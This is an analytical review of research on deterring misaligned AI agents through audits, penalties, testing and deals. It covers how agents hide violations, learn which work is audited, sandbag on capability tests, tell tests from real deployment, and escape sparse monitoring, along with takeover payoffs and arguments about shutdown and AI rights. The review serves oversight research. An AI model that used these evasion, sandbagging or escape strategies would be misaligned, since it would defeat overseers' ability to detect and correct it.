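The word "private" in the condition also matters. A human who forges receipts spends their own time and money, but an AI agent that rewrites a log uses the overseer's computers, and Gans and Holden note that this need not cost the agent anything. If hiding is free for the agent and complete, every agent with anything to gain from a violation will commit one.

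The overseer can make the clean-up impossible or harder, for example by keeping logs on a machine the agent has no permission to change. If the clean-up reduced an agent's payoff by more than 3, none of the 1,000 agents would use it. The overseer can also reduce the gain from a violation. If the best permitted action became worth 1.6 more, the gain of the 20 agents would fall to 1.4, less than they would lose by cleaning up. An audit rate of about 7% at the original penalty of 19 would then deter them.

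In *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Nordqvist (2026) concludes that companies should check who can change their records. Nordqvist also cautions that Gans and Holden did not try any of these controls in an operating company.

The overseer can also use scores instead of penalties. Suppose a shortcut scores 10 on a routine test and 2 from a careful reviewer, while honest work scores 6 on both. If the reviewer sees a quarter of the work, the shortcut averages 8, more than honest work. If the reviewer sees half, both average 6, even though the shortcut isn't equally good work. Gans and Holden therefore consider training the agent to be averse to uncertain scores. A sufficiently averse agent avoids the shortcut because it might score 2.

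Making agents more cautious has the same weakness as penalties. More cautious agents hide at least as much as before, and caution works only if the shortcut still does worse than honest work under the reviewer who should expose it, after subtracting the effort of hiding it. If concealment takes 1 point of effort and raises that reviewer's score for the shortcut from 2 to 8, the shortcut is worth at least 7 under either evaluator, and no amount of caution helps.

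### Keeping the draw secret

An agent that knows which of its actions the overseer will inspect can behave well in those and violate in the rest. Suppose one of the 20 agents can give up 0.6 of its payoff to find out whether an audit is coming. At a 5% audit rate, no audit is coming 95% of the time, and the agent can then fake without risk. The expected payoff of this strategy is 0.95 × 3 − 0.6 = 2.25. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this payoff because the agent never fakes when an audit is coming.

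The overseer has to audit at least 80% of the work to make the strategy unprofitable. This is the minimum audit rate in Gans and Holden's result, which applies when an agent can find out, at some cost, whether its work has been selected for audit. Larger penalties do not lower this minimum. A policy of rare audits and severe penalties is the most vulnerable, because an agent that checks will nearly always find that its work was not selected.

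A leak also distorts the overseer's estimate of how much misconduct occurs. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) studies overseers that audit a random fraction of an agent's episodes to estimate its overall violation rate. An overseer that audits 20% of episodes, for example, would multiply the violations it finds by five to estimate the total. In a simulation of 500 episodes, an artificial agent knew in advance which ones would be audited. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of episodes, but the estimated rate was 0.0%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 6.1%.

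Zhu and colleagues measure a leak on a scale from 0, when audited and unaudited episodes look identical to the agent, to 1, when it can always tell them apart. The estimated violation rate can be too low by at most the leak times the share of episodes that go unaudited. If 20% of episodes are audited and the leak is 0.25, the estimate could miss violations in up to 20% of episodes (0.25 × 80%).

More audits reduce the error in the estimate but don't eliminate it. They also supply more data, which narrows the confidence range around a number that is still wrong, so the range can exclude the true rate after fewer episodes than before.

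The safest solution is to choose what to audit after the agent has acted, so the agent cannot learn the choice in advance. Zhu and colleagues recommend this wherever a later audit can measure the same thing as an earlier one. Some checks have to happen earlier, for instance when a privacy policy forbids storing the data the auditor needs, or when the system must decide whether to ask a user for approval. An audit after the fact also cannot stop the action.

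There is little evidence so far that real models exploit such leaks. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, followed a planted instruction to behave differently when it saw an audit notice. The notice fully revealed which episodes were audited, but the model's violation rate differed by only 7.5 percentage points between audited and unaudited episodes. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that a model would do this without such an instruction, and their analysis assumes that an audit always recognises a violation.

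In the scheme that Karamuk and colleagues designed for private datasets, the owner must commit to the data cryptographically before the draw, so that nobody can alter the selected items afterwards. The owner could still leave items out of the dataset, and discovering this takes outside evidence. An overseer of AI agents has the same difficulty with actions missing from the log.

Even a secret draw protects poorly if the agent can influence its odds. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines audits of the factors that models give as reasons for their answers. When the chance of an audit depended on what the agent reported, a simulated rational agent left factors out. A minimum audit rate that applied regardless of the report made it truthful again. Real language models moved in the predicted direction, most clearly the two strongest ones in longer interactions.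 The paper treats this as a tendency, not as proof that the models had worked out the best strategy.

### Tasks with no permitted way to succeed

An agent sometimes receives a task that it cannot complete by any authorised means. If it earns nothing for reporting this and would only forfeit the reward if caught cheating, it loses nothing by trying to cheat. Let V be the reward for apparent success and p the probability of detection. If the attempt takes no effort or resources, its expected value is (1 − p)V, which is above zero unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden think this incentive helps explain the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

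Hochberg similarly concludes that, in training, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating when a task is unsolvable and both cheating and hiding it are easy.

If an agent receives credit w for honestly reporting that the task cannot be done, it stops when w is at least (1 − p)V. With V equal to 1 and a 50% chance of detection, a credit of 0.5 is enough. At 5%, the credit has to be 0.95, so stopping must earn almost as much reward as success. Adding a penalty of 9 at 5% detection lowers the credit needed to 0.5, and a penalty of 19 lowers it to zero.

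Hochberg also finds that rewarding honest reports of failure doesn't always select for concealment, unlike a penalty alone under the conditions he describes. Taking away the reward for cheating doesn't always select for concealment either, but the developer has to recognise the cheating first.

Generous credit may lead the agent to give up on tasks it could have solved. Suppose the effort of an honest attempt reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, and the agent can still stop and collect the credit if the attempt fails. With a credit of 0.5, the attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a 4% chance of success. With a credit of 0.95, the minimum rises to 40%. An overseer who can check whether a task was really impossible could give credit only for correct reports, but for difficult tasks this check may be as hard as solving the task.

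A similar problem arises after an agent has broken a rule. Suppose the overseer must fine a confessed break-in at least 3 to deter break-ins, but an agent that has already broken in expects to lose only 2 by carrying on quietly. The agent will carry on. A fine below 2 would make it confess but would be too low to deter the break-in, so leniency cannot achieve both aims.

Gans and Holden propose a separate, larger penalty for continuing a violation. If an agent expects to lose 4 by continuing, it will confess and lose 3 instead. This applies Stigler's marginal deterrence to a violation in progress. It fails if the agent can easily continue without leaving evidence, or if a cap on fines prevents a large enough penalty.

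### Unknown goals and abilities

In the models so far, the overseer knows what each type of agent can do, even if it can't tell the types apart. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules get the best results from people (or here, AI agents) with private information. In its framework, an agent's type includes its goals, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain, and the overseer is unsure about all three.

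Their central assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, a strong programmer can deliberately fail a coding test that a weak one cannot pass. The overseer therefore needs to consider only rules under which every type of agent has reason to report its abilities honestly and follow the resulting instructions. The rules must also deter an agent from understating its abilities and then disobeying the instructions meant for a weaker agent.

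Bergemann and colleagues apply this to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. The overseer tests a model, then decides what it may do. Whether the test helps depends on how ability and bias are correlated.

Suppose an AI system buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the system knows the right amount. A slightly biased system wants to spend $10,000 more than that, and a very biased one $30,000 more. If the company knew the bias, its best policy would be to let the system spend any amount up to a cap of $90,000 for the slightly biased system or $70,000 for the very biased one.

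If the more capable system is also the less biased one, the company can offer the $90,000 cap to any system that passes a hard test and the $70,000 cap to the rest. Both systems prefer the higher cap, but only the more capable one can pass the test, so the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

If the abler system is the more biased one, the company would want to give the lower cap to systems that pass the test. The abler system would then fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the overseer can do no better than giving every system the same permissions, and that testing for ability does not help. With equal numbers of the two systems, the best single cap in the example is about $77,600.

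Nobody knows in general which case applies to advanced AI. The result raises a concern about any policy that ties stricter safeguards to stronger performance on dangerous-capability tests, since such a policy gives a strategic model a reason to do badly on them. This matters less if a developer can get a model to show its full ability without the model's cooperation.

Uncertainty about a system's goals is itself a reason for tighter limits. The company would set the same $77,600 cap for a system it knew would overspend by about $22,400, even though the average overspend in the mixed group is only $20,000. Bergemann and colleagues describe a narrower range of possible biases as better interpretability. They find that interpretability and average alignment can substitute for each other when an overseer sets permissions, but improving either one helps more when the other is better.

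Some of their results are much more optimistic. When several agents know different things about each other, the overseer can reward each one according to how well its reports fit with the others', and can in principle obtain any outcome it wants. In another example, a weak AI monitor chooses a stronger system's rewards from a menu set by the overseer. The overseer can design the menu so that the stronger system acts ideally, even if the monitor is biased in a way the overseer doesn't know.

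Both results are probably upper bounds. The first assumes that rewards are free, unlimited and effective, much like Gans and Holden's scalable penalties. The second assumes that the monitor can see how biased the stronger system is. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised.

### Tests that look like deployment

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the overseer can neither punish an AI system nor limit its actions, so its only sanction is refusing to deploy the system. The overseer runs tests that present the same choice as the real task, between a good action and a bad one. An aligned system prefers the good action, whereas a misaligned one prefers the bad action only in the real task, where its choice has consequences.

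If the misaligned system knew when it was in a test, it would behave well until deployment and the tests would be worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the overseer can impose imperfect recall, which means the system remembers none of its earlier choices and cannot tell whether the present one is a test. An overseer might do this by resetting the system each time or by running many identical copies. Since every occasion looks the same to the system, it has to use the same strategy each time, although that strategy can involve choosing at random.

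Suppose the misaligned system gains 1 from taking the bad action in deployment, loses 1 from taking the good action and gets nothing if the overseer doesn't deploy it. The overseer deploys only systems that take the good action in every test, which an aligned system always does. The misaligned system would lose 1 if it always took the good action and would never be deployed if it always took the bad one, so it does best by mixing the two. With one test, its best plan is to take the good action 25% of the time, so it passes 25% of the time. With four tests, it takes the good action 40% of the time and passes about 2.6% of the time. With ten, it passes about 0.04% of the time.

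Chen and colleagues call this screening. They also describe a disciplining effect, which helps when the misaligned system values deployment more highly. If the system gains 9 from the bad action, it will accept deployment even if it has to take the good action almost 90% of the time. The overseer can commit to deploying any system that takes the good action in slightly under 90% of a large number of tests. The misaligned system will meet that standard and, because it can't tell tests from deployment, will behave the same way in deployment.

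Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful a bad action is. If a bad action does the overseer as much harm as a good one does good, a system that behaves well 90% of the time is worth having. If a bad action does 1,000 times as much harm, the system must behave well at least 99.9% of the time. Discipline cannot achieve that here, so the overseer has to rely on screening when the potential harm is severe.

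An overseer can still screen systems without committing to a deployment rule in advance, but the strongest discipline requires commitment. The overseer could also vary the number of tests at random, without altering the system's memory. This works only with commitment, because the overseer must sometimes deploy a system without knowing whether it is aligned, and a misaligned system will then certainly take the bad action.

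Advanced systems may be able to tell a test from real use. Chen and colleagues show that, with commitment and enough tests, screening remains almost perfect even if the system sees clues that partly reveal whether it is being tested.

Vojta and Tomáš argue in a forum post that the clues that a situation is a test or real will be strongest in the most important situations. Even if a strategic system finds no flaw in a test, it can consider how much effort the situation would take to fake and whether anyone would have made that effort. A multiple-choice question about seizing power takes almost no effort to write, so the system should assume that it is a test and behave. Months of work inside an AI company, with a large and consistent body of internal documents, would be extremely hard to fabricate. The evaluator would have to keep all the details consistent, because the system could recognise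 the test from only a few contradictions.

If this is right, adding more tests doesn't help, because a misaligned system that saves its bad action for situations that take too many resources to stage will pass every test that can be staged. Chen and colleagues' result does not cover this case, because it requires the real task to resemble the tests closely enough that the system can't be sure whether it is being tested. Vojta conjectures, but does not prove, that important tasks always take a lot of resources to fake, because they need a lot of real information.

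One commenter on the post replied that a system cannot know when its test was built. What looks like 2026 might be a simulation run in 2032, when faking a complex environment could be much easier. Vojta answers that a system with a real chance to take over in 2028 can ignore a possible test in 2032, because if it succeeds, nobody will run the test. That seems sound for a takeover but doesn't extend to ordinary violations, because a coding agent that fakes a result in 2028 doesn't prevent anyone from testing it later.

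Overseers could make tests more convincing by giving the system less information in deployment as well as in tests. Restricting information only in tests would backfire, since the system could then infer from full access that the situation is real. But a system that knows little about a company can't do much useful work for it.

Vojta considers tests built from real work the most promising option. An AI company that already uses its models for research can test them for sabotage on genuine projects, at a small fraction of what an outsider would pay to invent comparable ones. The company still has to prevent any sabotage from having consequences, and its precautions may reveal to the model that it is being tested. For example, someone who tests a model on a real grant proposal they have already submitted has to hide the confirmation email and the expired deadline.

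The ratio of tests to real uses also affects whether misbehaviour is caught before it does harm. Suppose a system misbehaves at random with a small probability and can't tell tests from real uses. If a developer ran ten tests before each real use, the system would be caught before doing harm about ten times out of eleven. With one test for every 100 real uses, it would do harm first about 99% of the time.

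## Can an AI system be penalised?

In the models so far, a caught agent receives a penalty, R, that it would rather avoid. People can lose money, liberty or a career, but what an AI system has to lose is much less obvious. Legal scholars disagree about whether ordinary sanctions could deter an AI system and whether it would be wise to build one that could be deterred by them.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that the law can deter machines without blaming them. Their main example is an AI trading system whose only goal is profit. It discovers by itself that it can make more money by "spoofing", which means placing large orders to move a price and then cancelling them. If nobody intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, no person is guilty of a crime. The machine can't properly be blamed either, because it can't respond to moral reasons. But it compares the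 expected results of its actions, and in their view that is all Becker's theory of deterrence requires. Critics of Becker object that real offenders rarely calculate like this, and that it wrongs people to punish them purely to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a machine designed to maximise a score.

### Building sanctions into the machine

Their proposal needs a machine with a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a number. Whoever deploys the machine makes sure the formula subtracts legal sanctions. In their example, manipulating the market is worth 10 if it goes unnoticed and 8 if the authorities detect it, because detection harms the user's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation is worth 9.6 on average, so the machine manipulates. If detection also brings a legal sanction of 100, the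 average falls to −10.4 and the machine trades honestly.

At that detection rate, any sanction above 38 would have been enough. But the calculation uses the machine's estimate of the chance of detection. If it estimates 5%, manipulation is still worth 4.9 with the sanction of 100, and the machine goes back to spoofing. Nerantzi and Sartor also assume that the machine can predict detection but can't influence it, which rules out the concealment that causes most of the problems in Gans and Holden's model.

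They would not make sanctions as large as possible. An enormous sanction would stop a machine from breaking a law even in an emergency that justified it, and the authorities will sometimes accuse the wrong machine. They also consider a machine that checks each action against the law and refuses illegal ones whatever the profit. They prefer a machine that weighs sanctions against gains, partly because the same mechanism then handles civil law, where it can be better for everyone if a party breaks a contract and pays damages. A hybrid could forbid the gravest crimes, such as homicide, and attach large sanctions to the rest. For severe harm, a ban seems clearly safer, since a large enough gain would outweigh any finite sanction.

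Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is much more sceptical of incentives. AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. Developers might be able to build in such values, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, which is the kind of conflict the law on human agents largely exists to control. An agent that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, which better incentives don't help with, as when a customer service agent misstates its company's policy.

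The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Nerantzi and Sartor describe a machine whose utility function includes only its user's interests, so the user pays the fine and the machine needs no money of its own. This avoids the conflict of interest with the user, but the machine then has the same incentive as the user to hide violations from the authorities. A bigger difficulty is that someone must be able to write down and edit the utility function. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that such machines were rare and mostly found in laboratories. Today's leading agents are language models, whose behaviour comes from training, and they contain no formula to which a developer could add a fine.

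### Four sanctions and whom they affect

Suppose an overseer catches the coding agent from the earlier example faking a test. The overseer could retrain the model, reject the work, restrict the agent or shut it down, or make the developer or user pay. These sanctions affect different parties, and only some are penalties in the sense the theory requires.

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it fakes less often. This can work even if the model has no preferences about being retrained. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, therefore counts weight updates as deterrents only if the main reason for making them is that the AI doesn't want them. An update could deter a model that wants to keep its goals and expects bad behaviour to get them changed. But such a model has a reason to behave well only where it expects retraining,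 so it may hide its goals until it believes training is over.

Rejecting faked work only takes away the reward the model would have received for it, so it deters faking only when the overseer catches practically every fake. After training, the model may have no reward to lose, because a deployed model usually receives no score. Rejection then matters only if training has left the model with a preference for succeeding at its tasks.

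Shutdown is the closest equivalent to a severe punishment, but how well it deters an agent depends on what the agent expects if it behaves. Suppose a model values each month in use at 1. If it expects to run for 24 months, it loses 24 by being retired immediately, and a 5% audit rate then deters fakes worth up to about 1.3. If it expects its developer to replace it next month anyway, the same threat deters only fakes worth up to about 0.05. It is also unclear who loses when an overseer stops one of a thousand identical copies. If the copies share a goal and the other 999 keep pursuing it, the loss may be close to zero.

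Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this problem makes legal penalties wholly ineffective against misaligned AI systems. Companies routinely retire software that works badly, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to delete or reprogram it. A misaligned system that understands this already expects to be deleted or reprogrammed, so the threat of further sanctions adds nothing, much as Stigler's thief, who will lose a hand however much he steals, has no reason to stop at $5. The argument is strongest for a system that expects its developer to discover its goals soon, because one that expects to pass as well behaved for years still has something to lose.

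Shutdown and restriction have an advantage over every other sanction because they prevent an agent from doing further damage with the access it has lost, whatever its goals.

Finally, liability affects people and companies, who care about money. It can't deter the model directly, but it gives developers and users a reason to train, monitor and restrict it. Nerantzi and Sartor would require whoever deploys an agent to maintain a compliance mechanism, and users might have to pay for the agent's violations even when they were not at fault. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a current research project, similarly proposes reserving punishment for people who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly. But a company, like Shavell's injurer, can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost many times its value. Salib and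 Goldstein also expect that rules that work only by holding people accountable will fail once AI systems operate without human oversight.

### Penalties in training

Gans and Holden's most optimistic result depends on a penalty that the overseer can raise at will. A company can write any number into a training objective, but the model doesn't own that number and can't lose it. The training program uses the number to calculate how to adjust the weights, and the model's later preferences depend on which adjustments happened to reduce the penalties.

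Suppose the coding agent stops faking tests after a period of training with audits. It may have come to dislike faking, it may dislike getting caught, or it may have learned that auditors tend to check tasks with a certain layout and be honest only on those. All three preferences earn the same score in training, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the agent has. After deployment, an agent that dislikes faking stays honest, one that dislikes getting caught fakes when it thinks nobody will check, and one that learned the layout fakes on tasks with any other layout. Only the agent that dislikes getting caught weighs gains, penalties and detection as a cost-imposition argument assumes, and even its dislike may not be proportional to the penalty in the training objective.

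Some training methods also limit the effect of large penalties on the model's weights. The model attempts the same task many times, and the training program divides the scores by how widely they vary. If auditors catch one fake in a group of twenty attempts, a penalty of 1,000,000 produces almost the same update as a penalty of 1,000, because it also makes the scores vary about a thousand times as much. With these methods, an overseer that already uses heavy penalties can't make up for halving the number of audits by doubling the penalty.

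### Gains that remove the enforcer

Some violations would destroy the overseer's ability to punish. In the extreme case, an AI system permanently takes control from the people responsible for it. An agent that gains the power to rewrite audit records or its own permissions does the same thing on a smaller scale.

For these violations, the detection probability p is misleading because it does not account for when detection happens. If investigators were certain to discover a takeover within a week, p would be 1 and the formula p ≥ G/(G + R) would predict perfect deterrence. But by then nobody could impose the penalty or take back the gain.

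It is clearer to split the attempt into three outcomes. Let s be the probability that it succeeds and d the probability that it fails and the overseer notices. Success is worth W more to the agent than its best permitted action, a detected failure costs it R, and an undetected failure changes nothing. The attempt is then worth

sW − dR.

Here is an example in which success is worth 1,000 and the penalty is 19.

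| Outcome | Probability | Value to the agent | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt succeeds | 2% | 1,000 | +20 |
| It fails and the overseer notices | 90% | −19 | −17.1 |
| It fails and nobody notices | 8% | 0 | 0 |

The attempt is worth 2.9 on average, so the agent makes it, even though it will almost certainly fail and face punishment.

If the overseer improves its investigations until it notices every failed attempt, an attempt still gains the agent about 1.4 on average. If it instead installs an alarm that stops one in four attempts that would have succeeded, the chance of success drops from 2% to 1.5%, the chance of a detected failure rises to 90.5%, and an attempt loses the agent 2.2 on average. The alarm affects far fewer attempts than the investigations do, but it deters the agent because it turns successes into failures.

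More generally, even an overseer that notices every failure can't deter the agent unless the chance of success, s, is at most R/(R + W), which is just under 1.9% in the example. If success were worth a million instead of 1,000, the limit would be about 0.002%. When the possible gain is this large and the penalty is capped, the safety argument depends almost entirely on how unlikely success is.

Carlsmith separates two ways of influencing an AI system's choices, and each affects a different part of this calculation. Restricting its options removes routes to success or makes them less likely to work, which lowers s. Shaping its incentives in other ways leaves the routes open but makes them less attractive compared with good behaviour.

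Occasional inspection does little to restrict an agent's options if the agent needs only a few steps. In Carlsmith's example, an agent needs five unnoticed actions to escape, and an overseer checks one action in a thousand. The agent escapes 99.5% of the time. At the coding agent's 5% audit rate, it would still escape 77% of the time. Checking every action doesn't help either if the check is too slow, for instance if an alarm goes off at night and no one reviews it until morning.

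Carlsmith worries most that very advanced systems will find strategies that people can't anticipate or recognise. Blocking those strategies would take better-than-human help, which people might be able to build up from weaker or more specialised AI systems that they trust. If they had to rely on systems that they don't trust, those systems might collude with the one they are supposed to watch. He is therefore most optimistic about restricting the options of earlier, weaker systems.

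### Paying for good conduct

Carlsmith is wary of punishing AI systems at all, partly because their interests may matter morally. If they do, punishment would have to be as humane and proportionate as it should be for people. He also fears a future in which powerful agents routinely threaten one another, because some would carry out their threats. He prefers to make good behaviour more rewarding.

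In the takeover example, a small reward for good behaviour is enough to deter the attempt. Suppose the overseer gives a well-behaved agent a reward that the agent values at 4. An agent that attempts a takeover loses this reward if the overseer detects the attempt, and if the attempt succeeds, it gets the 1,000 but not the reward. It therefore loses the reward in 92% of cases, an average loss of 3.7, which is more than the 2.9 that the attempt was worth. If the agent had a 50% chance of success, however, the reward would have to be worth about 490, even if the overseer detected every failed attempt.

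*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, focuses on weaker systems. An early schemer is a model that secretly works against its developer but has at most about a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control. Better models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals, so even a modest offer from the developer could be better than its alternatives.

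The model would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knows about. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract itself. Most of the money would probably stay invested for years, until better tools could show whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The model could then choose any harmless use for the money.

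One problem is that nobody knows what goals such a model has. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, or saving a copy of the model and rewarding it once researchers can work out what it valued. Offers can also create the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a news article on these proposals, points out that a model might treat an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming as a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

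The article also describes an early test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, the chance to object to a task openly instead of lying to the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objection to Fish. The test is weak evidence that payment works, but better evidence that giving a model a permitted way to object helps.

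Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law so that AI systems gain from peace. They model a game in which humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack, meaning to try to disempower the other side permanently. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

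A right not to be deleted could solve this by making surrender less terrible, but whether it does depends on the exact payoffs. If the law moved 1,500 from humans to AI systems that submit to human control, the systems would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get from leaving the systems alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because the systems need more than 1,000 to submit and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this outcome to peace.

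Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because trade creates value instead of transferring it. A contract not to take over the world would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But billions of ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a new medicine, would make peace steadily more valuable. With their numbers, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 more than peace, so expected future trade worth more than 2,000 to each side removes the incentive to attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace stable but doesn't guarantee that the two sides reach it.

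Property would also give an AI system something a court could take away, and Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as necessary before the law can impose duties on AI systems directly. But Kolt warned about agents with their own finances, and such an agent could spend its earnings on improving its chances in a conflict. Whether the rights reduce risk overall depends on whether the value of trade grows faster than the agent's ability to win a conflict.

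### Would anyone keep the promise?

Someone who promises a reward has a standing reason to cheat, because a promise that works must be fulfilled every time, whereas a successful threat takes little to maintain because nobody triggers it. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this to object to the whole approach of making deals with AI systems. In the post's example, a company plans to offer shares to its model in return for ten years of good work. Someone at the company asks why it should hand over real shares when it controls everything the model sees and could show it forged contracts.

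The argument has four premises. The first is that for every honest offer there is a deceptive one that the model can't tell apart from it. The second, which follows from the first, is that the model will behave the same way under either. The third is that the deceptive offer uses fewer of the developer's resources. The fourth is that a developer should choose the offer that uses fewer resources when both produce the same behaviour. It follows that a rational developer never makes an honest offer. A model clever enough to see this will not believe any offer, so the deceptive ones fail too.

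Commenters on the post disputed most of these premises. Convincing fakes are hard to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, became suspicious of one test scenario partly because of an oddly placed "the" in its instructions. A model could also ask for confirmation from an outsider whose writing style it knows. If it detected the fraud, it might quietly sabotage its work, which could cost the company more than the shares. Deceiving one model may also lead later models to refuse deals, so a company that expects to make many deals has a reason to be honest. The commenter who made a similar point about repeated deals conceded that a good record on small deals may count for little when the stakes suddenly become large.

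Humanity may also gain little by deceiving a model. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that satisfying a model with limited goals would take a tiny fraction of the resources that humanity stands to gain. This weakens the case for deceiving such a model, but not for deceiving one whose goals have no limit.

The main disagreement is still over how far a model can check an offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* stresses how vulnerable models are to deception by the people who control what they see. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks advanced systems will be good at working out the truth, which helps anyone who is telling it. Either way, the more a model doubts an offer, the larger the offer has to be. If the agent in the takeover example thought that only one offer in ten was genuine, the payment would have to be worth about 32 instead of just over 3.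 Redwood Research notes that a company can compensate for doubt by offering more, but that implausibly generous offers are harder to believe.

Developers also undermine their own credibility whenever they deceive models in safety tests. The tests that Chen and colleagues describe depend on a model being unable to tell whether its situation is real, but a deal works only if the model can recognise the offer as real. According to Transformer, Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" tag to real situations, including real offers, and compensate models they have deceived in tests. For the tests to keep working, companies would sometimes have to leave the tag off real situations, because otherwise a model could treat every untagged situation as a test.

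*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding much of the problem by starting with deals that both sides can complete and check soon. If a model reports a security hole, the company can confirm it within days and pay at once, so neither side has to trust the other for long. But no quick check can confirm that a model will never attempt a takeover, so a deal about that still requires the model to trust the company's promise for years.

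## When the payoffs are misestimated

The overseers in the examples so far knew what a violation was worth to the agent, how often audits would expose it and how much the agent minded being caught. A real overseer has to estimate all three. In the coding-agent example, with a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 19, the agent faked every time if a fake was worth 1.1 to it instead of 1. Small errors in the other two estimates have the same effect. If audits miss one in ten of the fakes they check, the detection probability falls to 4.5% and the agent gains 0.1 per fake on average. The gain is about the same if the agent minds the penalty of 19 only as much as the overseer expected it to mind a penalty of 17.

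Errors compound when they all lead the overseer to set the penalty too low. The break-even penalty is G(1 − p)/p, where G is the agent's gain and p is the probability of detection. A penalty of 28 is enough if the gain is 30% higher than the overseer thinks, if detection is 30% less likely, or if the penalty matters 30% less to the agent. If all three are true at once, the penalty has to be about 51.

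Errors in the detection probability do more damage when audits are rare. The table shows the effect of overestimating it by one percentage point.

| Estimated detection probability | Break-even penalty | Break-even penalty if the true probability is one point lower | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.1 | 12% |
| 5% | 19 | 24 | 26% |
| 2% | 49 | 99 | 102% |

At an estimated 1%, the same error would mean that audits catch nothing, and no penalty would be large enough.

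Auditors also make mistakes. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a check that wrongly passes a fraction ε of bad work and wrongly fails the same fraction of good work has only 1 − 2ε of the deterrent effect of an error-free check. If ε is 10%, the break-even penalty rises by a quarter. They let ε vary between tasks, so a penalty large enough for the average task may be too small for the hardest tasks to check.

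The gain is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because the overseer may not know everything the agent stands to get. The overseer may count the reward for passing a test but overlook that faking the result lets the agent start the next rewarded task sooner. An agent may also act on a gain that doesn't exist, for instance because it misunderstands how its grader works.

An overseer that minimises its costs will tend to aim for break-even, since anything beyond it looks like waste. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in simulated computer networks, where a defender places decoys at random and an attacker chooses a target. The standard solution makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker and assumes the attacker will pick the one that suits the defender best. In one 16-device network, this defence had a predicted score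 of −63 but scored about −80 against attackers who chose randomly among the tied targets, not much better than the −84 for spreading decoys evenly. Planning for an attacker who makes some mistakes lowered the predicted score by about 2 points, but did better in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual attacker rationality. It did slightly worse only against attackers who reliably chose their best target.

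### An adversary looks for the overseer's mistakes

A capable agent has many ways to misbehave and needs only one that the overseer has misjudged. Suppose an overseer estimates how much the agent would lose on average from each possible violation, with normally distributed errors, and makes sure every estimated loss is at least two standard deviations above zero. A violation estimated exactly at that margin has a 2.3% chance of being profitable. Among 100 such violations with independent errors, the chance that at least one is profitable is about 90%. An agent that can tell which violations are profitable can choose only those, even though an agent choosing at random would usually lose.

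Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described a related effect in decisions without an adversary. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options the average is 1.54, and the same calculation for 100 gives about 2.5. In the illustration, the agent's best opportunity is therefore, on average, about half a standard deviation on the profitable side.

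The effect is weaker if one option is clearly better than the others, but it fades more slowly than the original paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the average disappointment with three options spaced one standard deviation apart is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original.

Selection can make an overseer's estimation errors more harmful in two ways. When the overseer chooses the audit policy that looks best, it is likely to choose one whose risks it has underestimated. The agent then looks for the violation whose value the overseer has underestimated. The agent's search is more dangerous because the agent may know the true payoffs.

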